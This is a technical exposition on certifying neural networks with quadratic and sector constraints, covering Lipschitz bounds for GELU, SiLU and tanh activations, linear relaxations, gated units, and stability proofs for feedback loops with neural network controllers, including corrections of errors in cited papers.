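Products between neurons also give valid constraints for GELU, since w + 0.17 and w − v + 0.17 are non-negative for every neuron. One example is (w₁ + 0.17)(w₂ − v₂ + 0.17) ≥ 0. Unlike the ReLU products, these have linear and constant terms, so the vector in the quadratic form must include the constant 1.

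### The incremental constraint and a false certificate

With α + β = 1 and αβ ≈ −0.1455, the slope restriction for GELU becomes

Δw² − ΔvΔw − 0.1455Δv² ≤ 0.

This is the ReLU constraint Δw² − ΔvΔw ≤ 0 with added slack. The exact coefficient is 0.14552, which a program should round up to 0.1456 because rounding down to 0.1455 excludes the steepest chords. The matrix for (Δv, Δw) is then [0.2912, 1; 1, −2].

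Leaving out the slack can produce a false certificate. Consider the function

f(x) = GELU(x) + GELU(−x),

which has the same weights as the ReLU network for the absolute value. With a multiplier of 2 for both neurons, the expression that must be non-positive is

−(Δw₁ − Δw₂ − Δx)² + (1 + 4 · 0.1455 − ρ)Δx².

The smallest possible ρ is therefore about 1.582, which gives a Lipschitz bound of 1.2578. This equals the true Lipschitz constant, because the slope of f is twice the slope of GELU minus 1, and it reaches its maximum of 2 · 1.1289 − 1 = 1.2578 at x = √2.

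With the interval [0, 1], the slack disappears and the program wrongly certifies a Lipschitz constant of 1. The function f rises from 1.1739 at x = 1.4 to 1.2996 at x = 1.5, a slope of about 1.257. A guaranteed safe distance computed from the false bound would be 26% too large.

Correcting only the upper end of the slope interval is not enough. Reference tables often list only a function's Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, for example, lists 1.13 for GELU, which readers can easily mistake for the interval [0, 1.13].

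| Slope interval in the program | Bound for f | Status |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 1 | False |
| [0, 1.1289] | 1.1289 | False |
| [−0.1289, 1.1289] | 1.2578 | Exact |
| [−1.1289, 1.1289] | 2.2578 | Sound but loose |

The correct interval can still give a loose bound. GELU(x) − GELU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the program returns 2.2578. The bound is loose because, as with ReLU, the incremental constraints must also cover biases that place both neurons at their steepest points.

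### Methods that fail when α is negative

Many Lipschitz methods set α = 0, which removes every term containing αβ. For leaky ReLU, the bound remains valid but becomes looser, because [0, 1] contains the true slope interval. For GELU, the assumption excludes the function's negative slopes. The original ECLipsE algorithms assume α = 0, as do several methods for training networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* points out that this assumption rules out non-monotone activations.

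The bound given by the product of the weight matrices' norms also assumes slopes of at most 1, so for GELU it needs an extra factor of 1.1289 per activation layer, or about 4.3 over twelve layers. RS-LMI, the faster of the two methods in *A Scalable Approach*, assumes an activation with Lipschitz constant 1 and would need the same correction.

Constraints between neurons fail for non-monotone activations when their proofs require a non-decreasing function. For example, (w₁ − w₂)(v₁ − v₂) ≥ 0 is false for GELU at v₁ = −2 and v₂ = −1. The outputs are w₁ ≈ −0.046 and w₂ ≈ −0.159, so the product is about −0.113. Doubly hyperdominant and Zames–Falb multipliers both rely on this inequality, so neither family applies directly to GELU.

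The two-neuron inequality for differences, (Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 2Δw₁Δw₂ ≥ 0, also fails for GELU. Suppose v₁ goes from 0 to 1 while v₂ goes from −2 to −1. Both inputs rise by 1, so the first term is zero. The first output rises by 0.841 and the second falls by 0.113, so the left side is about −0.19.

### Shifting and scaling the slopes

Subtracting αv from the output repairs these constraints. For GELU, w + 0.1289v has slopes between 0 and 1.2578, so

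r = (w + 0.1289v)/1.2578

has slopes in [0, 1] and is zero at v = 0. Every constraint for functions with these two properties applies to r, and substitution turns it into a constraint on w. The two-neuron inequality becomes

(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 1.264(Δw₁ + 0.1289Δv₁)(Δw₂ + 0.1289Δv₂) ≥ 0.

In the example above, its left side is about 0.02. The multipliers for monotone functions become usable in the same way.

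A second repair centres the slope interval on zero. Control engineers call it a loop transformation, because it moves a linear part of the nonlinearity into the rest of the system. The new output is

r = (2w − (α + β)v)/(β − α),

whose slopes lie in [−1, 1]. The slope constraint then reduces to Δr² ≤ Δv², with matrix [1, 0; 0, −1]. For GELU, 2w − v equals GELU(v) + GELU(−v), the function f from the worked example. The transformation therefore divides f by its Lipschitz constant.

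Neither repair changes the Lipschitz bound of a given network if the program uses only the separate slope constraints. Both are invertible changes of variables, so the transformed LMI is equivalent to the one that keeps α and β. They are useful because they let existing methods handle negative slopes.

The loop transformation is also useful in training, where the weights are unknowns too. The original LMI contains products of weights and multipliers, which makes the search non-convex. *A Scalable Approach* applies the transformation and then uses the inverse of the multiplier matrix as an unknown, so that the resulting LMI is linear in the new unknowns. But the original weights, which determine the training loss, are related to these unknowns by a non-convex equation. The method, Lip-Loop, therefore alternates between updating the weights and solving an SDP, and it is not guaranteed to reach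 the best solution.

On handwritten digits, Lip-Loop produced a network with a certified Lipschitz bound of 9.8 and 97.1% accuracy. An earlier SDP-based training method, which sets α = 0 and fixes the multipliers in advance, reached 13.2 and 96.3%. Unconstrained training gave 140.6 and 96.5%. The paper does not name the activation function used in these tests, so they provide no specific evidence about GELU. The improvement over the earlier method may come from optimising the multipliers during training rather than the slope interval.

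### Keeping α and β in the recursion

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* keeps general values of α and β for every neuron and eliminates one layer at a time. For GELU, each step of the recursion replaces Mᵢ₋₁ by

Mᵢ₋₁ − 0.1456Wᵢ₋₁ᵀΛᵢWᵢ₋₁

before inverting it. A large multiplier can make this matrix indefinite, and the recursion then stops.

The paper gives SiLU as one reason for this extension. However, the paper's guarantee that every step has a solution relies on αβ ≥ 0, a condition that both SiLU and GELU violate.

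The two variants that solve small SDPs do not need this condition. If Mᵢ₋₁ is positive definite, the matrix above stays positive definite for a small enough Λᵢ. Mᵢ is Λᵢ minus a term of second order in Λᵢ, so it is positive definite as well. A solution therefore always exists, although a small multiplier may give a loose bound.

The fastest variant does fail, because it replaces [α, β] by [0, β] or [α, 0] and needs both ends to have the same sign. A different formula can take its place. For a single multiplier λ per layer, the smallest eigenvalue of Mᵢ is largest at

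λ = 2/(β(β − α)‖Wᵢ₋₁Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢ₋₁ᵀ‖).

For GELU, the numerator divided by β(β − α) is about 1.41, compared with 2 in ECLipsE-Fast. With this choice and one hidden layer, the method's bound is never worse than the norm product bound, which uses a factor of 1.1289.

The main experiments of *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* use ReLU, ELU and leaky ReLU. As the input region shrank, the paper's bounds for leaky ReLU networks with up to 60 layers came close to the size of the gradient at the region's centre, which is a lower limit on any valid bound. These results support the treatment of positive α but do not test negative slopes.

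### Convex envelopes

Optimisation researchers also enclose these functions on an interval between a convex and a concave envelope. The convex envelope is the highest convex function that never exceeds the activation there, and the concave envelope is the lowest concave function that never falls below it. Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022) derive both for SiLU and GELU in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions*.

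The usual alternative is a McCormick relaxation, which encloses each operation in a formula separately. For SiLU, it treats v and the logistic function as unrelated factors. Wilhelm and colleagues call the resulting error the dependency problem. On the interval from −5 to 5, multiplying the ranges of the two factors gives a lower bound of −4.97, while SiLU never falls below −0.28.

The table compares these enclosures with quadratic constraints in the lifted SDP for one neuron. For v restricted to [−5, 5], it gives the range of w that each allows at v = 0, where the true value of w is 0.

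| Description of SiLU | Lowest w | Highest w |
|---|---|---|
| McCormick relaxation of the product | −3.13 | 3.13 |
| Sector [0, 1] | −2.50 | 2.50 |
| Sector [0, 1] and w ≥ −0.2785 | −0.28 | 2.50 |
| The same with w ≥ v/2 | 0 | 2.50 |
| The same with the sector narrowed to [0.006, 0.994] | 0 | 2.47 |
| Convex and concave envelopes | 0 | 2.47 |

The constraint w ≥ v/2 holds because F(v) − ½ has the same sign as v. It also holds for GELU, and Mish satisfies w ≥ 0.6v for the same reason. The narrower sector is valid on this interval because the logistic function stays between 0.0066 and 0.9934 there. A few simple constraints thus match the envelopes at v = 0 to two decimals.

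Envelopes are the tightest convex description of one neuron on a given interval, and Wilhelm and colleagues report that they greatly reduce global optimisation time. But like the triangle relaxation of ReLU, they describe each neuron separately and do not bound how its output changes between two inputs.

### Linear relaxations on GELU, SiLU and Mish networks

Linear relaxations, the approach that α-CROWN uses, have been tested on networks with all three functions. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLiR, which works for any activation with a known Lipschitz constant. For a chosen slope m, the upper line is mv + b, where b is the largest value of φ(v) − mv on the neuron's interval. The lower line uses the smallest value. Every slope gives a sound line, so SLiR can adjust the slopes freely to tighten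 the bound on the network's output.

GELU, SiLU and Mish have no closed formula for b, so SLiR encloses each function between two piecewise linear curves and computes b from them. It builds these curves once, before it starts adjusting slopes. The soundness proof requires a valid Lipschitz constant for the activation. Using 1 for GELU, which is too small, could make the curves invalid, and the certificate with them.

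Kern and colleagues tested SLiR on convolutional image classifiers with 100 images per network. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 1/255 for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The table shows how many images each method certified. The third column gives the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample, an upper limit on what any method could certify.

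| Images | Activation | No counterexample | SLiR | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | GELU | 92 | 75 | 70 |
| MNIST | SiLU | 86 | 76 | 47 |
| MNIST | Mish | 92 | 66 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | GELU | 60 | 21 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | SiLU | 61 | 23 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mish | 60 | 20 | 1 |

The gap is smallest for GELU, for which α-CROWN has a hand-made relaxation. α-CROWN splits Mish into many elementary functions and encloses each one separately, which causes the same kind of loss as a McCormick relaxation. Adjusting the slopes contributed much less to SLiR's results. Before any adjustment, SLiR certified 72, 76 and 63 of the MNIST images for GELU, SiLU and Mish, respectively. Two older methods with fixed lines also certified 76 for SiLU.

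In the MNIST runs, SLiR was slower than α-CROWN for GELU (5,794 seconds against 3,488) but faster for Mish (6,213 seconds against 16,172).

Kern and colleagues do not compare SLiR with semidefinite programs, so it is unknown whether quadratic constraints would certify more of these images. The tanh benchmark of Khalife and colleagues gives some reason to expect tighter bounds in wide networks, but with more computation. Khalife and colleagues' procedure for fitting and proving constraints requires only polynomial approximations with known errors, so it could also produce constraints for GELU and SiLU.

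### Gated units

A gated unit multiplies an activation's output by a second linear function of the same input. In SwiGLU, the activation is SiLU:

p = w·g, with w = SiLU(v).

Here v and g are both linear in the layer's input. A constraint on v and w does not restrict p, so the program must also include the equation p − wg = 0. This is a quadratic equality if the vector includes the constant 1. If the ranges of w and g are known, multiplying their bound inequalities gives further constraints. For example, w ≥ −0.2785 and g ≥ l imply (w + 0.2785)(g − l) ≥ 0, which becomes linear after replacing wg by p.

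The product causes a more serious problem for bounds on output differences. If v and g both equal x, then p = x·SiLU(x), which grows like x² for large x. Its slope is already about 20 at x = 10 and increases without bound, so a SwiGLU layer generally has no finite global Lipschitz constant, and no incremental constraint that holds for all inputs can provide one.

A bound is possible when the inputs stay in a limited region. For two inputs with values (w, g) and (w′, g′),

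Δp = ½(w + w′)Δg + ½(g + g′)Δw.

If w and g never exceed A and B in size, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Δp² ≤ (A² + B²)(Δg² + Δw²).

We can add this incremental constraint to the LMI alongside the slope constraint for SiLU. Its accuracy depends on A and B, so the program first needs bounds on the values that reach each gate.

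## Centring the constraint when biases shift the equilibrium

When a network with biases is placed in a feedback loop, its neurons' inputs and outputs are usually nonzero at equilibrium. If a neuron's input v and output w have equilibrium values v* and w*, their deviations from equilibrium are δv = v − v* and δw = w − w*. Proving that the loop returns to equilibrium requires constraints on δv and δw, but an ordinary sector bound constrains v and w.

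A loop whose next state is c − k·tanh(x), with k = 1.2 and c = 1 + 1.2·tanh(1) ≈ 1.914, has an equilibrium at x = 1. tanh satisfies the sector [0, 1] through the origin, but at x = 1 that sector allows any output w from 0 to 1, so the next state could be anywhere from 0.714 to 1.914. The sector alone therefore cannot prove that a loop starting at x = 1 stays there.

The neurons can have non-zero resting values even if the state rests at 0. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, use the controller

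u = 1 − ReLU(1.5x + 1) + ReLU(1.5x − 1),

which equals −sat(1.5x). With the next state 1.5x + u, the loop rests at x = 0 and u = 0, but the two neurons rest at v* = 1 and v* = −1.

### From the equilibrium to the offset sector

An offset sector is a sector bound with its corner at (v*, w*) instead of the origin. Setting one up for a system with next state Ax + Bu and a controller u = f(x) takes four steps.

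1. Find the equilibrium: a state x* and an input u* with x* = Ax* + Bu* and u* = f(x*).
2. Pass x* through the network. The first layer has v* = Wx* + b and w* = φ(v*), the next layer takes this w* as its input, and so on.
3. For each neuron, find bounds α and β on the slopes of all chords from (v*, w*) to the rest of the graph.
4. Write the constraint (δw − αδv)(βδv − δw) ≥ 0.

Subtracting the equilibrium's equations from the general ones removes every bias. In the first layer δv = Wδx, and in later layers δv = Wδw, where δw comes from the previous layer. The stability LMI therefore has the same form as for a network without biases, and the equilibrium values affect it only through α and β.

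The first step requires solving a nonlinear equation, since f is the network. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (Pauli, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by adding an integrator to the controller, which accumulates the difference between a reference r and the measured output Cx. This difference must be zero at rest, so x* and u* follow from two linear equations, x* = Ax* + Bu* and Cx* = r. The integrator's state makes up any gap between the network's output and u*.

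The usual model for the whole procedure is Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. They choose an interval around v* for each neuron in the first layer, compute the resulting intervals in the later layers, and find an offset sector for each neuron on its interval. One LMI then shows that δxᵀPδx decreases at every step as long as the intervals hold. A second condition,

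WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ dᵢ²,

where Wᵢ is the row of first-layer weights for neuron i and dᵢ is half the width of its interval, keeps the ellipsoid δxᵀPδx ≤ 1 inside those intervals. Every trajectory that starts in this ellipsoid converges to x*.

The theorem allows a non-zero equilibrium, but neither of the paper's examples has one. Yin and colleagues set all biases to zero when training the controller for an inverted pendulum, so that the equilibrium stays at the origin. They analyse a car's steering on a straight road, where the equilibrium is also zero. Their second theorem, which covers uncertain systems, assumes a zero equilibrium.

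An offset sector bounds only the slopes of chords that end at the resting point. To use the slopes of other chords, Yin and colleagues add "off-by-one" constraints, the special case of the Zames–Falb multipliers that links consecutive steps. In the steering example, these constraints raised det(P⁻¹) from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶, where P describes the certified ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, not to the determinant itself as the paper states, so the volume grew by a factor of about 1.85 rather than 3.4.

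These constraints can also be written in terms of deviations, because a neuron has the same resting point at every step. But the chord constraint between two different neurons can fail for deviations if their resting points differ, just as it can for differences between two inputs. It still holds for the actual values v and w, but substituting v = v* + δv and w = w* + δw introduces linear and constant terms.

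### Tanh about a non-zero point

For step 3, the slope interval is always a valid sector, so tanh satisfies the offset sector [0, 1] about any point. A sector computed for the actual point can be tighter. The steepest chord from (1, tanh 1) has slope 0.816 (see the section on tanh), so [0, 0.817] can replace [0, 1] at that point. In the loop with next state c − k·tanh(x), the deviation after one step is −kδw. If the sector's upper end is β, then |kδw| ≤ kβ|δx|, so the loop converges from every starting point when kβ < 1. For k = 1.2, the sector [0, 1] gives kβ = 1.2, which is too large to prove convergence, but [0, 0.817] gives 0.98, which is small enough.

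The table shows the same calculation for other resting points v*, with c adjusted so that the loop rests at each one. The last column is the limit for stability close to the equilibrium, which is 1 divided by the slope of tanh at v*.

| v* | Offset sector, all v | k proved with [0, 1] | k proved with the offset sector | Limit near the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | 1 | 1 | 1 |
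| 1 | [0, 0.817] | 1 | 1.22 | 2.38 |
| 2 | [0, 0.582] | 1 | 1.71 | 14.1 |
| 3 | [0, 0.440] | 1 | 2.27 | 101 |

The further the neuron's equilibrium v* lies in the flat part of the curve, the more the offset sector improves on the sector [0, 1]. But it also falls further short of the true limit, because chords from v* that cross the steep middle of the curve are much steeper than the curve at v*. Restricting v to an interval around v* removes those chords.

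For such an interval, Yin and colleagues draw chords from the resting point to the two ends of the interval and set α to the smaller slope. This is correct for tanh because, as the other end of a chord moves along the curve, its slope rises to a single maximum and then falls, so the slope is smallest at one end of the interval. They leave β at 1 and note that it can be tightened. For positive v*, the tightest β is the slope of the chord to the lower end of the interval, unless the interval includes the point where the steepest chord is tangent to the curve, in which case β is that chord's slope. For v* = 1 and v between 0 and 2, the tightest β narrows the sector from [0.202, 1] to [0.202, 0.762].

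### What ReLU loses

Complementarity, w(w − v) = 0, changes its form at a non-zero resting point. For v* = w* = 2 it becomes

(2 + δw)(δw − δv) = 0,

or, multiplied out, δw² − δvδw + 2δw − 2δv = 0. The linear terms bring in the constant 1. The matrix now acts on (δv, δw, 1) and is

[0, −½, −1; −½, 1, 1; −1, 1, 0].

In a stability proof with a quadratic function δxᵀPδx, these linear terms restrict the multipliers as well as adding a row. At the equilibrium, the change in this function is zero, but the left side of the constraint w ≥ 0, which is now 2 + δw ≥ 0, equals 2. Any positive multiplier for this constraint would therefore make the weighted sum positive there, and the proof would fail. Without such constraints, the sum is zero at the equilibrium, and it can be non-positive everywhere else only if its linear terms cancel.

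Give complementarity a multiplier μ of either sign, and give w ≥ v, which reads δw − δv ≥ 0, a multiplier ν ≥ 0. The linear terms add up to (2μ + ν)(δw − δv), so μ must equal −ν/2. What remains is

(ν/2)δw(δv − δw) ≥ 0,

which is the sector [0, 1] with its corner at (2, 2). So in a global proof of this kind, the exact description of a single neuron proves no more than its offset sector. The same calculation gives the same result for a neuron that rests at a negative v*.

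The loss reflects a real change in behaviour. The loop with next state −k·ReLU(x) reaches 0 within two steps for every k. Adding the bias 2 + 2k moves the equilibrium to 2, where the ReLU has slope 1. Near this equilibrium, each step multiplies the deviation from it by −k, so the new loop does not converge for k ≥ 1, and no sound constraint could be used to prove that it does.

Products between neurons change as well. For two neurons that rest at positive values, w₁w₂ ≥ 0 does not imply δw₁δw₂ ≥ 0, since one output can rise while the other falls. But w* = v* for both of them, so w − v equals δw − δv, and the constraint

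(δw₁ − δv₁)(δw₂ − δv₂) ≥ 0

is valid and has no linear terms. A neuron that rests exactly at v* = 0 loses nothing, because its deviations are its values.

### Near the equilibrium, ReLU is linear

A ReLU with equilibrium input v* = 2 satisfies δw = δv as long as v stays positive. One with a negative v* satisfies δw = 0 as long as v stays negative. If no neuron has v* = 0, these equations all hold in some region around the equilibrium. Substituting them removes the neurons from the LMI and leaves a linear system whose eigenvalues determine its stability.

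*Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) uses this fact to write the controller as an affine function of the state in the region around the equilibrium. Its proof of convergence to the origin requires the constant term to be zero, which is not generally true of a trained network.

The exact equations hold only until the first neuron changes sign, and an offset sector can extend the proof further. For example, let the next state be

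1.5x − ReLU(x) + 1,

which has an equilibrium at x = 2. For positive x, the deviation halves at each step, which proves convergence from every x within 2 of the equilibrium. If x may fall to −L, the chords from (2, 2) have slopes between 2/(2 + L) and 1. The deviation is then multiplied by a number between 0.5 and 1.5 − 2/(2 + L), and this stays below 1 for every L < 2. The offset sector therefore proves convergence from every x between −2 and 6. No interval centred at 2 can do better, because the loop has a second equilibrium at −2.

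With several neurons, separate offset sectors can prove convergence on only part of the true region. The two-ReLU controller from the start of this section gives u = −1.5x for |x| < 2/3, which takes the state to 0 in one step. Offset sectors extend the proof to |x| < 1, but the loop converges from every |x| < 2. The sectors allow both neurons to leave their linear ranges at once, which cannot happen because one leaves only when x < −2/3 and the other only when x > 2/3. Describing the saturation as one function with one local sector recovers the whole region.

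### When the equilibrium is unknown or moves

The slope interval [0, 1] is valid about every point, so an LMI that uses it does not contain the resting values. Calafiore and El Ghaoui use this to prove a theorem for implicit controllers, whose hidden outputs w solve w = φ(Ww + Uy + b) for the measurement y. Feedforward networks are a special case. If the LMI for the controller without biases has a solution, and the activations satisfy the slope restriction as well as the sector bound, then any equilibrium of the controller with biases is globally exponentially stable. Their performance bound also carries over, but it then limits the cost of deviations from the equilibrium rather than of the state and input themselves.

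The theorem takes the equilibrium as given. With slope constraints, however, the same LMI also proves contraction, which implies that exactly one equilibrium exists, and the user does not have to compute it.

Contraction also limits the error when the equilibrium moves. Suppose the distance to the current equilibrium shrinks by a factor ρ < 1 at each step, and the equilibrium then moves by at most d. The new distance is at most ρ times the old one plus d, so in the long run it cannot exceed d/(1 − ρ). *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale et al.) derives tracking bounds for continuous-time systems whose parameters vary with time, including loops that combine a controller with an observer, and applies these bounds to a recurrent network that must follow a reference. A slow integral controller removes the remaining error, and the paper proves that the output converges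 to the reference by treating the controller's state as a slowly varying parameter.

The drawback is that every neuron must use the interval [0, 1], wherever its equilibrium lies. This can exclude loops that converge. The loop with next state c − 1.2·tanh(x) converges to its equilibrium from every starting point, as proved earlier with the offset sector [0, 0.817]. But the distance between two trajectories near x = 0 grows by a factor of almost 1.2 in one step, so the loop does not contract in the ordinary distance, and with a single state no choice of P changes that.

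Pauli and colleagues give both a global and a local proof for a reference that changes occasionally. The global proof uses the slope interval in an LMI that covers all references and starting points. They consider this LMI unlikely to hold for most trained controllers, which behave well near their training data and unpredictably elsewhere. The local proof uses offset sectors. A new reference generally changes v*, which requires recomputing the sectors and solving the LMI again.

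The exception is a network that receives only the tracking error r − Cx. Its input at rest is zero for every reference, so v* depends only on the biases. One set of offset sectors then works for all references, and the certified ellipsoid keeps its size and moves with the equilibrium. For other controllers, Pauli and colleagues use sectors that hold for a range of references. A reference governor, which adjusts the reference while the system runs, can then move the state to a distant target through a series of certified regions.

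*Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* uses a local incremental constraint, which lies between an offset sector and a global incremental constraint and takes its two points from two chosen sets. If the first set contains all permitted values of v and the second contains only v*, the constraint is an offset sector. If the second set is an interval known to contain v*, the constraint covers every possible resting point in that interval. For tanh with v* known to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the sector [0, 0.844] is valid, with an upper bound still well below 1.

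### Errors that invalidate the proof

The sigmoid does not lie in any sector through the origin, because its value at 0 is ½. *Imitation Learning with Safety and L^2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues, 2025) requires φ(0) = 0 in its definition of a sector but lists the sigmoid among the possible activation functions. Its lemma on local sectors assumes tanh, so the problem does not affect that lemma.

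One remedy is to subtract φ(0) from the activation function. *Data-driven discrete-time deep neural network-based modeling for dissipative systems* (Luong and Moon, 2026) does this for a recurrent network that must not release more energy than it receives. If h is the hidden state and W is the sum of the two matrices that multiply it, then Wh = W(h − φ(0)) + Wφ(0), so the bias must be −Wφ(0) to cancel the last term. The paper omits the minus sign both here and in the output bias. The method also leaves no free biases, so for tanh and ReLU, where φ(0) = 0, all biases must be zero.

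Working with differences avoids this restriction. In *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks* (Luong and Moon, 2026), the biases cancel, so they can take any value and the sigmoid needs no correction. But the paper prints one of its constraints with v and z (its symbol for the activations' outputs) where the proof needs Δv and Δz. Using that constraint as printed for a sigmoid network reintroduces the false sector.

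A sector that holds about one point may not hold about another. For v between −2 and 2, tanh lies in the sector [0.482, 1] through the origin. This sector is not valid for deviations from v* = 1, because the chord from there to v = 2 has a slope of 0.202, which is below 0.482. It is easy to use the wrong sector when a derivation drops the biases without redefining its variables. Biazetto and colleagues include a column of biases in their description of the controller but omit it a few equations later and keep their sectors centred at the origin. This centring is correct if all the neurons rest at zero, as they do without biases, but not in general.

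A numerical solver returns a point x̂ that is close to the equilibrium x*. If one treats x̂ as the equilibrium, the constants no longer cancel exactly, and one wrongly concludes that the loop converges to x̂. One can instead measure deviations from the true, unknown x* and choose α and β that are valid for every point where it could be. In the loop with k = 1.2, x − c + k·tanh(x) increases with x and is negative at 0.99 and positive at 1.01, so x* lies between them. The sector [0, 0.82] is valid for every equilibrium in that range and gives kβ = 0.984, which is still enough to prove convergence.

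A loop may have more than one equilibrium. The loop with next state 1.5x − ReLU(x) + 1 has a stable equilibrium at 2 and an unstable one at −2, and the solver's starting point determines which it finds. A successful global LMI rules out a second equilibrium, because it proves that all trajectories converge to the one being analysed. A local LMI rules out others only inside the certified region.

The equation for an implicit controller's hidden outputs may also have several solutions. Calafiore and El Ghaoui give a simple test for activations with slopes between −1 and 1. If the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of absolute values of W is below 1, each measurement determines the hidden outputs uniquely. The feedback loop can still have several equilibria. For example, the loop with resting states 2 and −2 passes the test because its only neuron does not feed back into itself, so W is 0.

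## Choosing between global and local constraints

A certificate built on global constraints is valid for all inputs. Local constraints usually give a tighter certificate, but it is valid only with a separate proof that every pre-activation v stays in its assumed interval.

### Local formulas for tanh

Suppose v lies in [−r, r]. The line from the origin to a point on the tanh curve becomes flatter as the point moves outwards, so the flattest such line ends at v = ±r. The local sector is therefore

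[tanh(r)/r, 1].

The derivative 1 − tanh²(v) is also smallest at v = ±r, which gives the local slope interval

[1 − tanh²(r), 1].

| r | Lower end of the sector | Lower end of the slope interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.924 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.482 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.0002 |

A program must round these lower ends down, for example to 0.761 at r = 1, because 0.762 would exclude the end of the curve.

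The slope interval widens faster because its lower end is the derivative at v = r, while the sector's lower end is the average of the derivative between 0 and r, which includes the steep part near the origin. For small r, the slope interval's lower end is about 1 − r² and the sector's is about 1 − r²/3, so the slope interval is about three times as wide. For large r, the slope interval's lower end falls like 4e^(−2r) and the sector's like 1/r. Bounding v therefore helps a pointwise proof over a much larger range of r than it helps an incremental proof.

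For an interval that is not symmetric about zero, let a be the endpoint nearer to zero and b the one farther away. The lower bound is tanh(b)/b for the sector and 1 − tanh²(b) for the slope. Both upper bounds are 1 if the interval contains zero. Otherwise, they are tanh(a)/a for the sector and 1 − tanh²(a) for the slope. On [1, 2], for example, the sector is [0.482, 0.762] and the slope interval is [0.071, 0.420].

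Two papers print these formulas with errors. For negative intervals, Fazlyab and colleagues give the two ends of the tanh sector in reverse order, which is harmless because the product in the sector inequality stays the same. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* has a more serious error in its formula for the upper slope of tanh, which uses the endpoint nearer to zero even when the interval contains zero. On [−1, 1], the lower and upper slopes both come out as 0.420, as if tanh were a straight line there. Its formula for the exponential linear unit (ELU), which equals v for positive v and γ(e^v − 1) for negative v, ignores how the curve flattens on the negative side. The paper's general rule, which takes the smallest and largest derivatives on the interval, is correct and covers both functions.

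The same rule works for other activations. For the sigmoid on [−r, r], both tanh formulas are evaluated at r/2 and divided by 4, and the sector has its corner at (0, ½). GELU's slope stays between 0 and 1 on [−0.75, 0.75], so methods that assume slopes in [0, 1] are sound for GELU on that interval.

### ReLU neurons of fixed sign

If the interval for v has zero in its interior, ReLU's sector and slope range both remain [0, 1], however short the interval is. The interval's endpoints can still tighten a bound through other constraints, such as the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. If the interval doesn't cross zero, the neuron is linear on it and several inequalities become equalities.

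| Constraint | Neuron always active | Neuron always inactive |
|---|---|---|
| w ≥ v | w = v | no change |
| w ≥ 0 | no change | w = 0 |
| Slope constraint | Δw = Δv | Δw = 0 |
| Chord constraint between two neurons | equality if both are active | equality if both are inactive |

Fazlyab and colleagues use these equalities in their SDP by letting the corresponding multipliers take either sign. In their matrix for the local ReLU constraint, a misprint omits the term −2diag(λ) from the block that multiplies w with itself, where λ holds the multipliers for complementarity. These multipliers can be negative, and with λ = −1 and no other terms, the printed matrix gives −2vw ≥ 0, which is false for every active neuron.

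Local constraints can tighten a Lipschitz bound when each neuron's input has a fixed sign, as an earlier example shows. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, but incremental constraints with slopes in [0, 1] give a Lipschitz bound of 2. For x between 0.1 and 1, the first neuron is always active and the second always inactive, so Δf = Δx and the bound is exactly 1. For x between −0.1 and 1, the inputs to both neurons cross zero and the bound returns to 2.

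The simplest way to impose these equalities is to substitute them, which removes the neuron from the LMI. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* keeps the neuron in the LMI unless its whole layer is linear, in which case it merges the layer with the next one. For a single active neuron, the slope constraint is −(Δw − Δv)² ≥ 0, and increasing its multiplier never worsens the bound. A solver can therefore return enormous multipliers that cause numerical errors. The method avoids this by first solving for the other neurons' multipliers, then setting the remaining multipliers to 100 times the average of the solved ones.

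### A loop that needs a local constraint

Consider the feedback loop with next state

x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.6·tanh(x).

The sector [0, 1] permits w = 0 at every x, meaning no control. The next state is then 1.1x, and the loop diverges. A stability proof that uses only this sector must therefore fail, even for starting points close to zero. No higher lower bound for the sector holds globally, because tanh(v)/v tends to 0 as |v| grows.

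No sound constraint could prove that every trajectory converges, because some do not. The control term never exceeds 0.6 in size, while the uncontrolled part grows by 0.1|x| at each step, so the state diverges if |x| is above 6. The boundary between convergence and divergence consists of two unstable equilibria at about ±5.9999, where x = 6·tanh(x).

For x in [−r, r], tanh satisfies the local sector [α, 1] with α = tanh(r)/r. This places w between αx and x, so the next state lies between 0.5x and (1.1 − 0.6α)x. The state shrinks at every step if α > 1/6, which holds for every r smaller than the magnitude of the unstable equilibria. Each step reduces |x| to at most 81% of its previous value for r = 2, and to at most 98% for r = 5. The local sector therefore certifies the entire region from which the loop converges to zero.

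The local slope interval covers a much smaller range of x. Two trajectories approach each other in one step if the slope 1.1 − 0.6(1 − tanh²(x)) is below 1, which requires |x| < 1.54. This limit comes from the system rather than the constraint, since the slope near x = 3 is about 1.09 and neighbouring trajectories there first move apart, although both later tend to zero.

### Proving that v stays in the interval

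For this loop, the proof that |x| never exceeds r uses the local sector, which is valid only while |x| ≤ r. The proof avoids circularity by induction. If |x| ≤ r at one step, the sector is valid at that step, so |x| shrinks and is still at most r at the next one.

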